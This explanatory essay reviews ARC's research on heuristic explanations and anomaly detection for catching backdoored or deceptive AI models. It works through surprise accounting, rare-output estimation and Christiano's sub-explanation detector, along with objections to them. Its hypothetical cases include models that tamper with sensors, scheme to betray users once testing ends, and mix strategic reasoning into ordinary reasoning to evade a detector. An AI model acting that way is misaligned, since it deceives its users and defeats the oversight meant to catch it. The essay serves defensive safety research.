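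The crudest explanation treats all cells as independent. It predicts 0.0001%, which leaves the excess unexplained. A better explanation accounts for gliders. The five cells of a glider appear by chance at a given place in the starting grid with a probability of about 0.004%. The space ahead of a glider is fairly likely to be empty, and a glider that meets nothing will pass the second sensor 100 steps after the first. This raises the estimate to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the original estimate but still less than half the true rate, partly because the explanation leaves out gliders that form later.

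The improved explanation also provides a test for new cases. It relies on a glider appearing and nothing getting in its way, and a program can check whether both happened. The explanation accounts for this instance of the pattern if they did, but not if two separate gliders set off the sensors. ARC was tentatively optimistic that a similar check would work for heuristic explanations in general, and more confident that it would work for cumulant propagation.

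### Testing a claim of independence by causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping in activity from other inputs, without deducing anything from the weights. Suppose someone claims that it doesn't matter whether the two factors in the product above come from the same input. To test this, they compute $z_1 + z_2$ on one input and $1 + z_2$ on another, then multiply the results. Over many pairs of inputs the average is 0, while the real computation averages 1. The difference shows that the claim leaves out the relationship that the covariance captured. Taking values from different inputs makes the two factors independent, so the test measures the same average that the presumption of independence would give.

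The three approaches therefore differ in how they treat what an explanation leaves out. A proof sets it to the most harmful values possible, causal scrubbing fills it with values from other inputs, and a heuristic explanation assumes it is unrelated to the rest. Gross and colleagues tried a cruder replacement on the models that find the largest number. They set to zero the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

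Causal scrubbing has the large practical advantage of working on networks that exist today, but it tests explanations only on the inputs people run. If a trigger occurs once in a billion inputs, a test on a million inputs will probably miss it. This may not matter for a detector built on clean data, since the trigger should be absent from that data anyway. But the detector still needs a separate criterion that favors smaller explanations, because the whole network, used as its own explanation, always passes the test.

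### Surprise accounting

ARC proposes to supply that reason by measuring how surprising a behaviour remains once people have an explanation for it. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The measure has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first part counts the details in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour is to occur by chance given those details. The best explanation has the lowest total.

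ARC's worked example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves that receive the same inputs and feed into one final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, and the task is to explain why.

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Someone may then notice that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. It could have been an AND gate, so this observation costs one bit. The total falls to

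$$1 + 256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 107.25 \text{ bits}.$$

Next they compare the NOT gates in the two halves. There are 15 pairs of matching positions, and the arrangement follows a regular pattern that makes the two halves tend to disagree. Recording this costs 15 bits. It raises the chance of TRUE only from 0.75 to 0.78125, and the total hardly moves:

$$16 + 256\log_2(1/0.78125) \approx 107.17 \text{ bits}.$$

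Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs, so this adds seven bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that the two halves always have opposite outputs. One of them must output TRUE, so the final OR gate must too. No uncertainty about the output remains, so the total is $23 + 0 = 23$ bits.

An exhaustive check of the circuit would also establish that it always outputs TRUE, but it would be a poor explanation. Christiano and colleagues observe that such a check replaces one mystery with another, which is why every step happened to work out. Each step adds a bit of surprise, bringing the total back to 256 bits. Surprise accounting thus shows exactly how a brute-force record can be correct and still explain nothing. But if a network has simply memorised a set of facts and no shorter account exists, ARC accepts a table of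 those facts as a good enough explanation.

### When does the best explanation include a backdoor?

Under surprise accounting, including a backdoor in an explanation always adds bits to name the trigger, and it saves bits elsewhere only if the data to be explained include triggered cases.

For example, a variant of the 20-bit model still outputs 1 when the first bit is 1, but the trigger is now a particular pattern in the last ten bits, which also makes the model output 1. Specifying the pattern takes 10 bits. The pattern appears in 1,024 of the 1,048,576 strings. Half of those already start with 1, so the backdoor changes the output on the other 512.

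Suppose first that people want to explain the model's output on all possible strings. Without naming the trigger, the best they can do is to treat the exceptions as chance. Among the 524,288 strings that begin with 0, the output is 1 on one in 1,024. Each of these 512 outputs carries 10 bits of surprise, and the other 523,776 carry a very small amount each:

$$512\log_2(1024) + 523{,}776\log_2(1024/1023) \approx 5{,}858 \text{ bits}.$$

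Naming the trigger removes all of this for 10 bits, so the best explanation includes the backdoor.

Suppose we want to explain the output on 10,000 trusted strings, none of which contains the trigger. The first bit predicts every output perfectly, so naming the trigger would add 10 bits to the explanation without improving its predictions. The best explanation therefore leaves the trigger out, and a detector can flag the backdoor when it fires.

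| Data to explain | Cost of naming the trigger | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,048,576 strings | 10 | about 5,858 |
| 10,000 strings without the trigger | 10 | 0 |
| 10,000 strings, with one output changed by the trigger | 10 | about 14 |

The last row shows that a single contaminated case can be enough to justify naming the trigger in the explanation. About 5,000 of the 10,000 strings begin with 0, and one unexplained output among them carries roughly 14 bits of surprise, which is more than the number of bits needed to name the trigger. Under a standard that tolerated errors on 0.1% of cases, that output could have gone unexplained. If the explanation also has to specify which ten of the 20 positions hold the pattern, naming the trigger takes about 27.5 bits, and three triggered cases are enough to justify it.

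The trigger in the original example was a single complete string. Over all strings, naming it takes 20 bits and reduces the remaining surprise by about 20.4 bits, so including it barely lowers the total. Surprise accounting therefore gives little reason to include a mechanism that affects one input, but good reason to include one that affects many and can be described briefly. A backdoor that an attacker can use in many situations is likely to meet both conditions.

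### Rare failures need the mechanism that detection leaves out

ARC expects to have to search for the explanation in parallel with training, adjusting both step by step, so that the explanation accounts for how the model was optimised, "including any possible backdoors". It does not plan to explain models only on clean data, so any triggered examples that someone has slipped into the training data will shape the explanation as well as the model. By the reasoning above, the explanation will then include the backdoor whenever this lowers the total surprise.

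This suits ARC's other main intended use for explanations, low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to care about such behaviour. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and inputs that were rare in training may become common in use. They suggest that a developer worried about deceptive alignment could define a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in deployment, then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe on inputs drawn from it.

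An explanation that omits the backdoor is useless for that purpose. In the 10-bit variant, someone who relied on "the output is 1 when the first bit is 1" would estimate that the model never outputs 1 on a string beginning with 0, when the true rate is one in 1,024. But a detector needs the explanation to make this mistake in order to recognise the backdoor.

Developers could avoid the conflict by producing two explanations, one over a wide distribution for estimating risk and one over the trusted set for detection. Or they could find one complete explanation and remove the backdoor's part when they need a detector. The first option gives up the help ARC expects from following the model through training, and the second works only if the backdoor's part can be separated from the rest.

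Wu and Hilton's experiments show how hard it is to estimate rare behaviour even without an adversary. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were the model's top prediction for the next token on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. They established the true probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the event.

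Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event likely more often and then corrects for having favoured them. In the 10-bit variant, one could draw strings so that half contain the trigger instead of one in 1,024. A quarter of the strings drawn would then begin with 0 and still produce a 1. Each counts for only 1/512, because the method draws triggered strings 512 times as often as they normally occur. The estimate is $1/4 \times 1/512 = 1/2{,}048$, which is correct. But this works only if someone can find the trigger.

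The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, are designed to avoid this search by recording the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolating from it. The better one splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. Recording $n$ inputs gives $n^2$ combinations, so 65,536 inputs would yield about 4.3 billion.

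Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The method that recombines activity came next, and the simpler extrapolation method barely improved on guessing the same value for every token. This is evidence against relying on current heuristic methods when a search for the rare inputs is feasible. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can be infeasible, as with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability. They also acknowledge that single tokens and random text are very different from the long sequences of actions that people worry about.

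*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces new scoring rules for estimates of a rare event's probability and a method that splits the event into a series of less rare steps. For example, if an input has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of six successive thresholds, given that it passed the one before, it has a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all.

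### Matching random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shifted to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a neural network will output. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. For a quantity between 0 and 1, 2,500 runs are enough to bring the typical error down to 0.01 or less. ARC wants an algorithm that reaches the same accuracy in the same time by working from the network's structure.

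This goal rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC presented it as the claim that a "mechanistic algorithm" can estimate anything at least as well as sampling can. The algorithm may use an explanation of the network, as long as the explanation is not much longer than the network itself. The principle is supposed to hold for every setting of the weights, including settings with no structure to exploit. ARC expects that a method that matches sampling in all these cases would beat it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

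*Competing with sampling* allows explanations to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm will read them instead of a person. This removes the need for human judgement, but it also makes cheating possible, since a correct "explanation" could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC adds a further input, the context, and chooses it at random only after fixing the explanation. The right answer depends on the context, and there are too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each.

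Progress so far has been on simple cases. The Alignment Research Center reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling at estimating averages of random products. It has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network) with random weights. Random weights contain no learned mechanisms, so success on them would not show that the methods can explain a trained model. An accurate average also would not show which mechanism produced a particular output, which an anomaly detector has to determine. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the programme, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full-time.

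### Facts with no explanation inside the network

ARC's approach assumes that an explanation exists. Its researchers call this assumption the no-coincidence principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* states it as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. The principle has some support in number theory, where Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

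Neural networks also learn facts about the world, which are harder to explain in this way. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives the example of a language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, but the model does not contain enough of that history to derive the name. Within the network, the association is just a pattern that held in the training data. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks ARC's programme is most likely to fail on them.

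An explanation that had to derive every fact would never be finished, so it must take some for granted, and the difficulty is deciding which. If any fact were allowed, the explanation could include the regularity "the model behaves well when asked to." That would make it useless for a detector, because a model that behaved well to avoid suspicion would fit the regularity as closely as an honest one, and the explanation would account for both. An explanation can therefore fail to distinguish two mechanisms by being too shallow, as well as by covering too much.

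ARC hopes to find a measure of quality that rewards an explanation for accounting for what matters most with limited capacity, rather than draw a fixed line between the two kinds of fact. One argument for this approach is that training already makes similar choices. A model memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it may derive the fact that apples and pears both fall from something more general. If the search for an explanation made the same choices as training, it would take for granted only what the model had memorised, which would not include a decision to deceive. But training devotes capacity to whatever improves performance, while the explanation would also have to devote capacity to scheming, which might not affect performance at all.

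Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, first replied that a formal framework for heuristic explanations would be worth having even if the plans for anomaly detection and low probability estimation changed. He expected it to be useful for something, much as a complete understanding of a network's inner workings would be. After further discussion, he accepted that ARC could not avoid empirical regularities in any realistic application, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still thought these regularities would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of heuristic explanation, but he came to see value in working on both at once.

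## What if the anomalous mechanism is already part of the explanation?

The best explanation of the trusted data may include sensor tampering, as Christiano conceded when he set out the idea for ARC in 2022. His remedy is to test each new case against sub-explanations, which keep some of the full explanation's mechanisms and drop others, such as tampering.

This would be simple if someone had labelled each mechanism as good or bad, but people may not be able to do that for a large network. Christiano's procedure only requires them to know that the bad mechanisms are rare in the trusted data.

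### How the procedure works

Christiano begins with a simplified case. A behaviour, such as the diamond appearing on camera, can come about for $N$ different reasons, and only one of them is at work at a time. Reason $k$ produces the behaviour with probability $p_k$, so the total probability of the behaviour is $p_1 + \dots + p_N$. The procedure has five steps:

1. People choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the combined probability of all the bad reasons, measured as a share of the behaviour on $D$.
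2. A program searches for an explanation of the behaviour on $D$ and lists the reasons in it.
3. The program calls a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on $D$:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)(p_1 + \dots + p_N).$$

4. When a new input shows the behaviour, the program calculates how much of it each plausibly good set accounts for, and takes the lowest figure.
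5. If that figure is too low, the program flags the input.

The procedure works without anyone knowing which reasons are good. The set of all good reasons is always plausibly good, because leaving out every bad reason reduces the amount explained by less than $\varepsilon$. The lowest figure among plausibly good sets therefore cannot exceed the figure for that set. If tampering alone produced the behaviour on the new input, the good reasons account for none of it, so the lowest figure is zero and the program flags the input.

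The value of $\varepsilon$ must be large enough for a plausibly good set to leave out all the bad reasons at once, because a new case might combine them. Suppose there are two kinds of tampering, each with a probability of 0.0006, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A plausibly good set can leave out either kind but not both. If each kind produces half the effect in a new case, every plausibly good set accounts for at least half of that effect, and the detector may let the case pass.

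In the vault example, people would use the procedure to choose between plans. They would accept a plan only if the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and every plausibly good set of reasons accounts for that prediction. This rule is cautious, since they would reject a plan if even one plausibly good set failed to account for the prediction.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's post, suspected that the detector would have to be a second AI, which might then need a third AI to check its reasoning. Christiano replied that there is no second AI. Finding an explanation and finding a suitable sub-explanation are both problems in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly, even if finding one is hard. People would not need to trust whatever did the search if they could check its results.

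### An example with five reasons

Suppose the diamond can appear on camera for five reasons, whose probabilities add up to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A plausibly good set must then account for at least 0.999 of the behaviour.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Probability | Share left without this reason | Does the detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
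| The lock keeps a thief out | 0.30 | 0.70 | No |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.0994 | 0.9006 | No |
| A power cut traps a thief | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes, wrongly |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Yes |

The three most common reasons add up to 0.9994, which is enough for a plausibly good set. Dropping any of them makes the total too low, so every plausibly good set contains all three. Four of the 32 possible sets qualify: the three common reasons alone, the three plus the power cut, the three plus tampering, and all five reasons.

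If a guard stops a thief on a new input, all four sets include that reason and account for the whole effect, so the detector doesn't flag it. If someone tampers with the cameras, two of the four sets leave tampering out, so the lowest figure is zero and the detector correctly raises an alarm.

The power cut is harmless, but two of the sets leave it out as well, so the detector raises the same alarm. In 10,000 new cases where the diamond appears, drawn from the same distribution, people should expect about six alarms, five for power cuts and one for tampering. They would have to investigate all six to find the tampering.

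When a single reason produces the behaviour, the procedure just compares that reason's probability with $\varepsilon$, so it has the same weakness as any test based on rarity. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would help in this example. At 0.0003, a plausibly good set must account for 0.9997 of the behaviour, so it has to include the power cut but can still leave out tampering. The detector would then flag only tampering. But at 0.00005, even tampering is too common to leave out, so only the full list qualifies and the detector misses the theft. People will notice the false alarms if $\varepsilon$ is too high, but they will see no sign that anything is wrong if it is low enough to disable the detector.

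Some effects also have more than one cause. If 70% of the effect on a new input comes from the lock and 30% from tampering, the lowest figure is 0.7, and the result depends on the threshold people choose. The simplified case with one reason at a time avoids this problem, but Christiano does not expect real explanations to separate so cleanly.

Xu's interview with Filan suggests how people might choose $\varepsilon$. If a million trusted examples contain no misbehaviour, the system probably misbehaves no more than about once in a million cases. Xu argues that, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution, a detector can flag every mechanism it has not seen before and raise false alarms only about once in a million cases. People can inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. More trusted data would make false alarms rarer. This assumes that people would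 recognise any misbehaviour in the trusted examples.

### Picking terms from a sum

The procedure needs limits on what counts as a sub-explanation. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond on a new input, and about one in 10,000 of the trusted cases resembles it. Without limits, someone could propose the sub-explanation "all five reasons, except on inputs like this one". That accounts for 0.9999 of the behaviour on $D$, so it is plausibly good, but it accounts for none of the behaviour on the new input. The detector would raise an alarm even though the diamond is there for the most common reason. The same kind of exception could be made for any input, so the detector would flag every input.

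Christiano requires that choosing reasons be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier, which rules out exceptions of this kind. Someone who drops "nobody tries to steal it" has to drop it on every input, and so loses 0.60 of the behaviour on $D$. Common reasons therefore have to stay in, because dropping one loses too much of the behaviour, and this protects ordinary cases from false alarms.

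Christiano describes the danger slightly differently, as a plausibly good set that explains any given new case. Such a set would defeat a detector that looked for the most favourable explanation. His procedure uses the least favourable one, so the problem is instead sets that don't explain the new case.

Even real terms in a sum can be small enough to leave out. Christiano imagines that the diamond looks stable because of a billion different types of object permanence, all equally important, and that $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. On a new input, the diamond stays put because of type 79,927,168. Leaving out that type loses exactly one billionth of the behaviour on $D$, so a plausibly good set can omit it, and the procedure cannot distinguish it from tampering. The same is true of the other 999,999,999 types, so every input would set off an alarm even though each is normal.

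A smaller $\varepsilon$ would solve this, but only if the trusted data are clean enough. To use one in ten billion, people would need to know that all forms of tampering together are rarer than that in the data. Christiano's alternative is to ask the AI for a whole distribution of plans, in which the reasons the diamond appears occur about as often as they do in the trusted data. Across such a distribution, leaving out one type of object permanence would still remove only a billionth of the effect, while leaving out tampering would remove far more if the plans relied on it.

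Christiano considers these false positives mild and manageable, but they show that the result depends on how finely the explanation divides the behaviour. If a coarse explanation treated object permanence as one reason with a probability close to 1, the problem would disappear. But if the explanation were so coarse that it grouped tampering and object permanence under "the image doesn't change", no sub-explanation could drop tampering without dropping everything else.

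ARC's method of tracking covariances through a network is one way to get separate terms. In late 2022, ARC was working on backdoor detection in the special case where this method accurately predicts how much a model's output varies on $D$. But removing a term can produce an impossible estimate, which leaves it unclear how much the remaining explanation accounts for. Christiano told another commenter on ARC's post that limiting the number of sub-explanations enough to avoid false positives was one of several steps that could fail.

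### A check that always comes out the same way

Tampering in the vault is a rare alternative to the ordinary reasons, so a sub-explanation can drop it with little loss. A deceptive model could be harder to catch because its bad mechanism might run on every trusted input and help produce its good behaviour. Dropping the whole mechanism would then leave the behaviour on $D$ unexplained.

Filan's example is a system that checks the date every day and turns against its users on day 50. On each of the 40 training days, the system behaves well because of the result of that check, so the check is already part of the explanation for its good behavior.

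Xu asks how someone could explain why the system never killed anyone during training. Anyone who examined the system would see that it first checks the date and will kill everyone if the date is late enough. This did not happen during training because the check always came out the same way, so the explanation has to include that fact. Xu calls this fact a lemma, an intermediate claim on which the rest of the argument depends. On day 50, the check comes out differently, so the lemma is false and the explanation no longer applies. The detector can flag this without any information about what the system will do next.

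This fits the procedure for sub-explanations if we can replace part of a mechanism with a constant as well as drop an entire reason. The check returns "before day 50" on all 40 training days, so replacing it with that constant gives a simpler explanation that still accounts for all of the behaviour on $D$. But this explanation wrongly predicts that the system will behave well on day 50.

Xu offers a more general rule that covers both a rare reason and a constant check. Under this rule, a new case is suspicious if some assumption removes a thousandth of the explanation's accuracy on the training data but all of it on the new case. In the five-reason example, "nobody tampers with the cameras" is such an assumption. So is "it is before day 50", which doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data.

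A deceptive model would probably not rely on a fixed date. Xu describes an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder and always concludes during training that it could not. Christiano gives an example without a hostile goal, in which an AI makes honest predictions but suspects that it is in a simulation built to influence it. This suspicion does not ordinarily affect its predictions, but at a key moment the AI decides that whoever runs the simulation has probably introduced an error, and it changes its prediction. In both examples, people could replace the AI's conclusion with its usual result throughout training and see no difference until the conclusion changes.

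The rule can cause false alarms, because many harmless things are also constant in training. Xu gives the example of a system trained only on data from before 2023, which would set off an alarm when given a date in 2024.

### Deceptive reasoning as a cause of good behaviour

Vikrant Varma gave a harder counterexample in the comments on ARC's post. He suggested that deceptive reasoning might cause some of the variation in a model's outputs on the training data, for example because the model had read ARC's post on anomaly detection. A good explanation of that variation would then have to include the deceptive reasoning.

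Christiano was not sure he fully understood the example, but he thought his procedure could handle it. Suppose the model chooses between telling the truth and turning on its users, and always chooses the truth on the training data. A good explanation must include this fact, or it would not match the model's behaviour. But because the choice is always the same, a sub-explanation can replace it with its average over the training data, which is also "tell the truth", and still explain how the outputs vary.

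Now suppose someone is about to steal the diamond and the model lies that the diamond will stay in the vault. The sub-explanation fixes the decision at "tell the truth", so it predicts that the model will report the theft. It does not account for the model's actual answer, so the detector raises an alarm.

This reply answers Varma if the decision to be honest is separate from the work of finding the answer. For example, a model might answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". It works out the right answer, decides whether to be honest, and then either gives that answer or reverses it. On $D$ the decision is always "honest", so replacing it with a constant doesn't change the output. When the model starts lying, the sub-explanation still predicts the right answer, so its prediction of the model's output is wrong every time.

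But a model could reach the same answers without making such a decision. It could score "yes" and "no" by how much each would advance its goal, then output the answer with the higher score. Suppose that on $D$ the right answer always scores 1 and the wrong answer 0.5, because the model expects people to punish mistakes. "Yes" and "no" then each have an average score of 0.75. Replacing both scores with their averages would make them equal, so the explanation would predict the right answer only half the time. No plausibly good sub-explanation could drop the scores in this way. And "the model outputs the answer with the higher score" would still be true after the model began to lie.

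A more detailed explanation could still catch this model. The right answer scores 1 on $D$ only because the model believes that people are testing it. If the explanation included that belief as a separate quantity, the quantity would have the same value on every trusted input, and a sub-explanation could hold it at that value. Once the model believed that testing was over, the sub-explanation would still predict right answers, but the model would give wrong ones. Christiano's reply therefore requires the explanation to include some quantity that is constant on the trusted data and changes when the model starts acting against its users. That quantity doesn't have to be an explicit decision to be honest.

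Varma's remark about reading ARC's post makes this less certain. A model that knew how the detector worked would have a motive to keep its strategic reasoning mixed with its ordinary reasoning, so that no such quantity stood out. It is unclear whether a model could do this and still perform well in training.

### Is wanting something a mechanism?

Filan pressed Xu on a similar point. Suppose an AI tampers with two sensors so that both show a diamond. "The AI wanted the sensors to show a diamond" explains both readings, and if the AI is good at getting what it wants, this explanation is reliable. It would also explain the readings equally well on days when the AI produced them by protecting the diamond.

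Xu replied that a mechanism has to be more detailed than this. The AI wanting a diamond to appear does not guarantee that its action will make one appear, so an explanation must also follow how the action works. In this case, the action has to interfere with each sensor in turn, which did not happen on the trusted data, or happened too rarely to be worth including in the explanation. But Xu admitted that the area was confusing and agreed that there is a compelling sense in which wanting something explains why it happened.

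He also thought the problem becomes simpler if the model only predicts what the sensors will show and does not choose actions. The detector can then check whether the model predicts a diamond for the usual reason, whatever the motives of the person or AI behind the plan. An AI may steal the diamond for the same reason that it used to guard it, but if the camera still shows a diamond after the theft, it will be for a different reason. Filan pointed out that this assumes the predictor is trying to predict. If the predictor is deceptive, motives matter again.

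### The usual reason for a betrayal

In 2025, after leaving ARC, Matolcsi made the objection about motives more forcefully. A scheming model always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, so it behaves well during training and betrays its users at the right moment. Both behaviors happen for the same reason, so a broad definition of "the usual reason" would cover the betrayal. A narrow definition would exclude the betrayal, but it might also exclude many harmless responses to new situations.

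There may be a definition that catches the betrayal without causing too many false alarms, and Matolcsi did not claim to have ruled one out. But he wrote that he had never understood why ARC believed there had to be one, and that it was hard to argue about details when so little was known about what the algorithm would look like.

Christiano's reply to Varma answers part of this objection. The motive may be the same throughout, but the model must reach a new conclusion, that the time for betrayal has come. A sub-explanation can keep the motive and replace the conclusion with its usual value. In the yes-or-no example, the rule "output the answer with the higher score" applied before and after the model began to lie, but the model's belief about whether it was being tested changed. If an explanation included only the motive, the detector would miss that change.

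A detector that flags every new conclusion would still raise false alarms, because a model also reaches new conclusions when it responds well to an unfamiliar situation.

Matolcsi also objects that the scheming model may already have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion in the trusted data. If so, the later betrayal would not be entirely new. He doubts that people can collect a trusted set varied enough to be useful and clean enough to contain none of these acts.

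The procedure tolerates contamination only up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model secretly works against its users in 2% of the trusted cases and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A sub-explanation that leaves out the subversion accounts for at most 98% of the behaviour, which is below the required 99.9%. Every plausibly good sub-explanation must therefore include the subversion, and the detector will not flag the later betrayal if it comes from the same mechanism. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.02 would let a sub-explanation omit the subversion, but any harmless reason behind less than 2% of the behaviour would then also set off an alarm. People would also not know to raise $\varepsilon$, because they could not see the subversion.

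When Xu discussed how people could know their trusted data were clean, he suggested comparing successive versions of a model. An untrained network with random weights cannot carry out a coherent plan to hack the sensors, so if the diamond appears after the network acts, it is probably there. People could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason after a more capable version acts. Xu called the question complicated and said he did not quite know how to resolve it. His suggestion also requires comparing reasons between versions, which is close to the problem that the clean data were supposed to help solve.

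### An unfamiliar idea of a diamond

One mechanism can cover both good and bad cases even if the model is not deceptive. Ramana Kumar, another commenter on ARC's post, pointed out that a mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a network, and those parts may not match human concepts. A group of components might act like object permanence on the trusted data without representing it. On a new input, those components could predict in their usual way that the camera will show a diamond, even though someone had replaced the real one. Varma suggested that a robber might deliberately exploit such a mismatch.

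Christiano answered that it does not matter if some explanations cover both the trusted data and the theft, as long as another explanation covers only the trusted data, because the procedure looks for that one. Kumar's objection succeeds only if every plausibly good sub-explanation also accounts for the theft.

Christiano did not think this could happen, although he was eager to see an example. He asked what would happen in the world to keep the diamond on camera, and what single set of components could naturally produce both that event and ordinary object permanence. Neither Kumar nor Varma gave a worked-out example in that discussion.

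Kumar also argued that the approach could not be proved wrong, because if the model knows that the diamond is gone, then by definition the usual explanation does not apply. Christiano disagreed and described two kinds of counterexample that people could look for. One is a model that intuitively "knows" the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. The other is a model that has learned in training to tamper with sensors through a complex plan, even though no heuristic argument separates the tampering from its normal behaviour. If ARC ever produced a working method, people could also test it on real backdoors and real tampering.

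### What would settle the disagreement?

Christiano's position depends on some quantity in the model's computation staying the same on trusted data and changing when the model betrays its users. Something inside the model presumably changes when it begins to behave differently, but it is less certain that a sub-explanation can isolate the change. A conclusion such as "the test is over" might be a single value in one model, but in another a faint pattern across thousands of components that also helps to produce ordinary answers.

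The search for an explanation must also find that quantity. Under surprise accounting, an explanation gains little by describing what determines whether a model behaves well if "the model behaves well" already predicts the trusted data. Xu's explanation includes the day-50 check because someone examines the system and asks why the check never led to disaster. An automated search would need a measure of quality that rewards explanations for answering that question.

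Christiano's procedure can ignore misbehaviour that makes up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted set, but if there is more, the procedure can fail even with a perfect explanation. Whether misbehaviour exceeds $\varepsilon$ depends on the particular model and its data, and people cannot tell by inspection if the model hides its misbehaviour well.

Finally, the rule for sub-explanations must let them replace a scheming model's conclusion with a constant without letting them leave out harmless cases. Matolcsi doubts that such a rule exists, while Christiano thinks it plausible. Testing either view requires an algorithm, and ARC's more recent account of the research does not offer one. The researcher who wrote it expects that working detection would solve deceptive alignment, but "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

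## How can a detector tell a harmful anomaly from a harmless new situation?

An explanation that fails on tampering may also fail on good behaviour that is merely new. If a thief arrives with an unfamiliar tool and the AI stops him in an unfamiliar way, the diamond is still in the vault, but for a reason that is absent from the trusted set. How often this happens depends on where the new cases come from, and Xu divides the problem by that source in his interview with Filan.

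### When new cases resemble the trusted set, and when they don't

Xu estimates a false positive rate on the order of one over the size of the trusted set $D$, or about one false alarm per million cases if $D$ has a million. This estimate applies only to what he calls the in-distribution half of the problem, where new inputs come from the same distribution as $D$.

This estimate is right for a single rare mechanism but can be too low if there are many. A harmless mechanism with probability $p$ causes a false alarm if it is missing from all $N$ trusted cases and then occurs in the next one, which has probability

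$$p(1-p)^N.$$

This is at most about $0.37/N$ for any $p$. But if a thousand harmless mechanisms each occur once in a million cases, about 370 of them will be missing from a million trusted cases, and the detector will raise a false alarm about once in 2,700 cases. People could at least estimate this rate in advance by counting the mechanisms that appear exactly once in $D$ and dividing by $N$.

The false alarm rate has no upper limit on out-of-distribution inputs. When Xu's system, trained on dates before 2023, goes into use in 2024, every input has an unfamiliar date, so the detector could flag all of them. Expanding the trusted set from a million cases to a billion would not help if they all came from the same years.

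People could inspect the first alarm and approve the new date, but Filan doubted that such changes stay isolated. He recalled Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Users insisted that the year was 2023, which no user had done in its training, and it ended up arguing with them. Approving the date is also risky. If a model were going to act against its users once 2024 arrived, the new date might be the only warning, and people would have told the detector to ignore it.

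A new input need not involve a new mechanism, and Xu hopes that most won't. Filan tested this hope with a recent example, a one-day revolt by part of Russia's forces. Xu thought that an AI journalist could cover the revolt as it covers anything else, by describing what its cameras show. The detector should flag the journalist only if it changed its method, for example by making things up or pretending that the revolt had not happened.

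Filan then imagined that an AI in charge of the Russian army suddenly had to plan against its own troops. A description broad enough to cover this, such as reasoning about military problems in general, would also cover a model waiting for its chance to take over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection and gave his own version, in which a meteor is about to hit the Earth. One AI does something drastic to deflect it, while another notices that people are distracted and starts a rebellion. Both respond to an event that never occurred in $D$ with a plan they have never used.

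### A clever defence looks as abnormal as tampering

Christiano had described the same difficulty for the vault in ARC's 2022 post, using a causal graph in which each event happens if at least one of its causes does. The diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it, or if someone tries and a clever defence stops them. A safe diamond looks undisturbed on camera and leaves the pressure plate beneath it undisturbed. A robber who tampers with the sensors can produce the same two readings when the diamond is gone.

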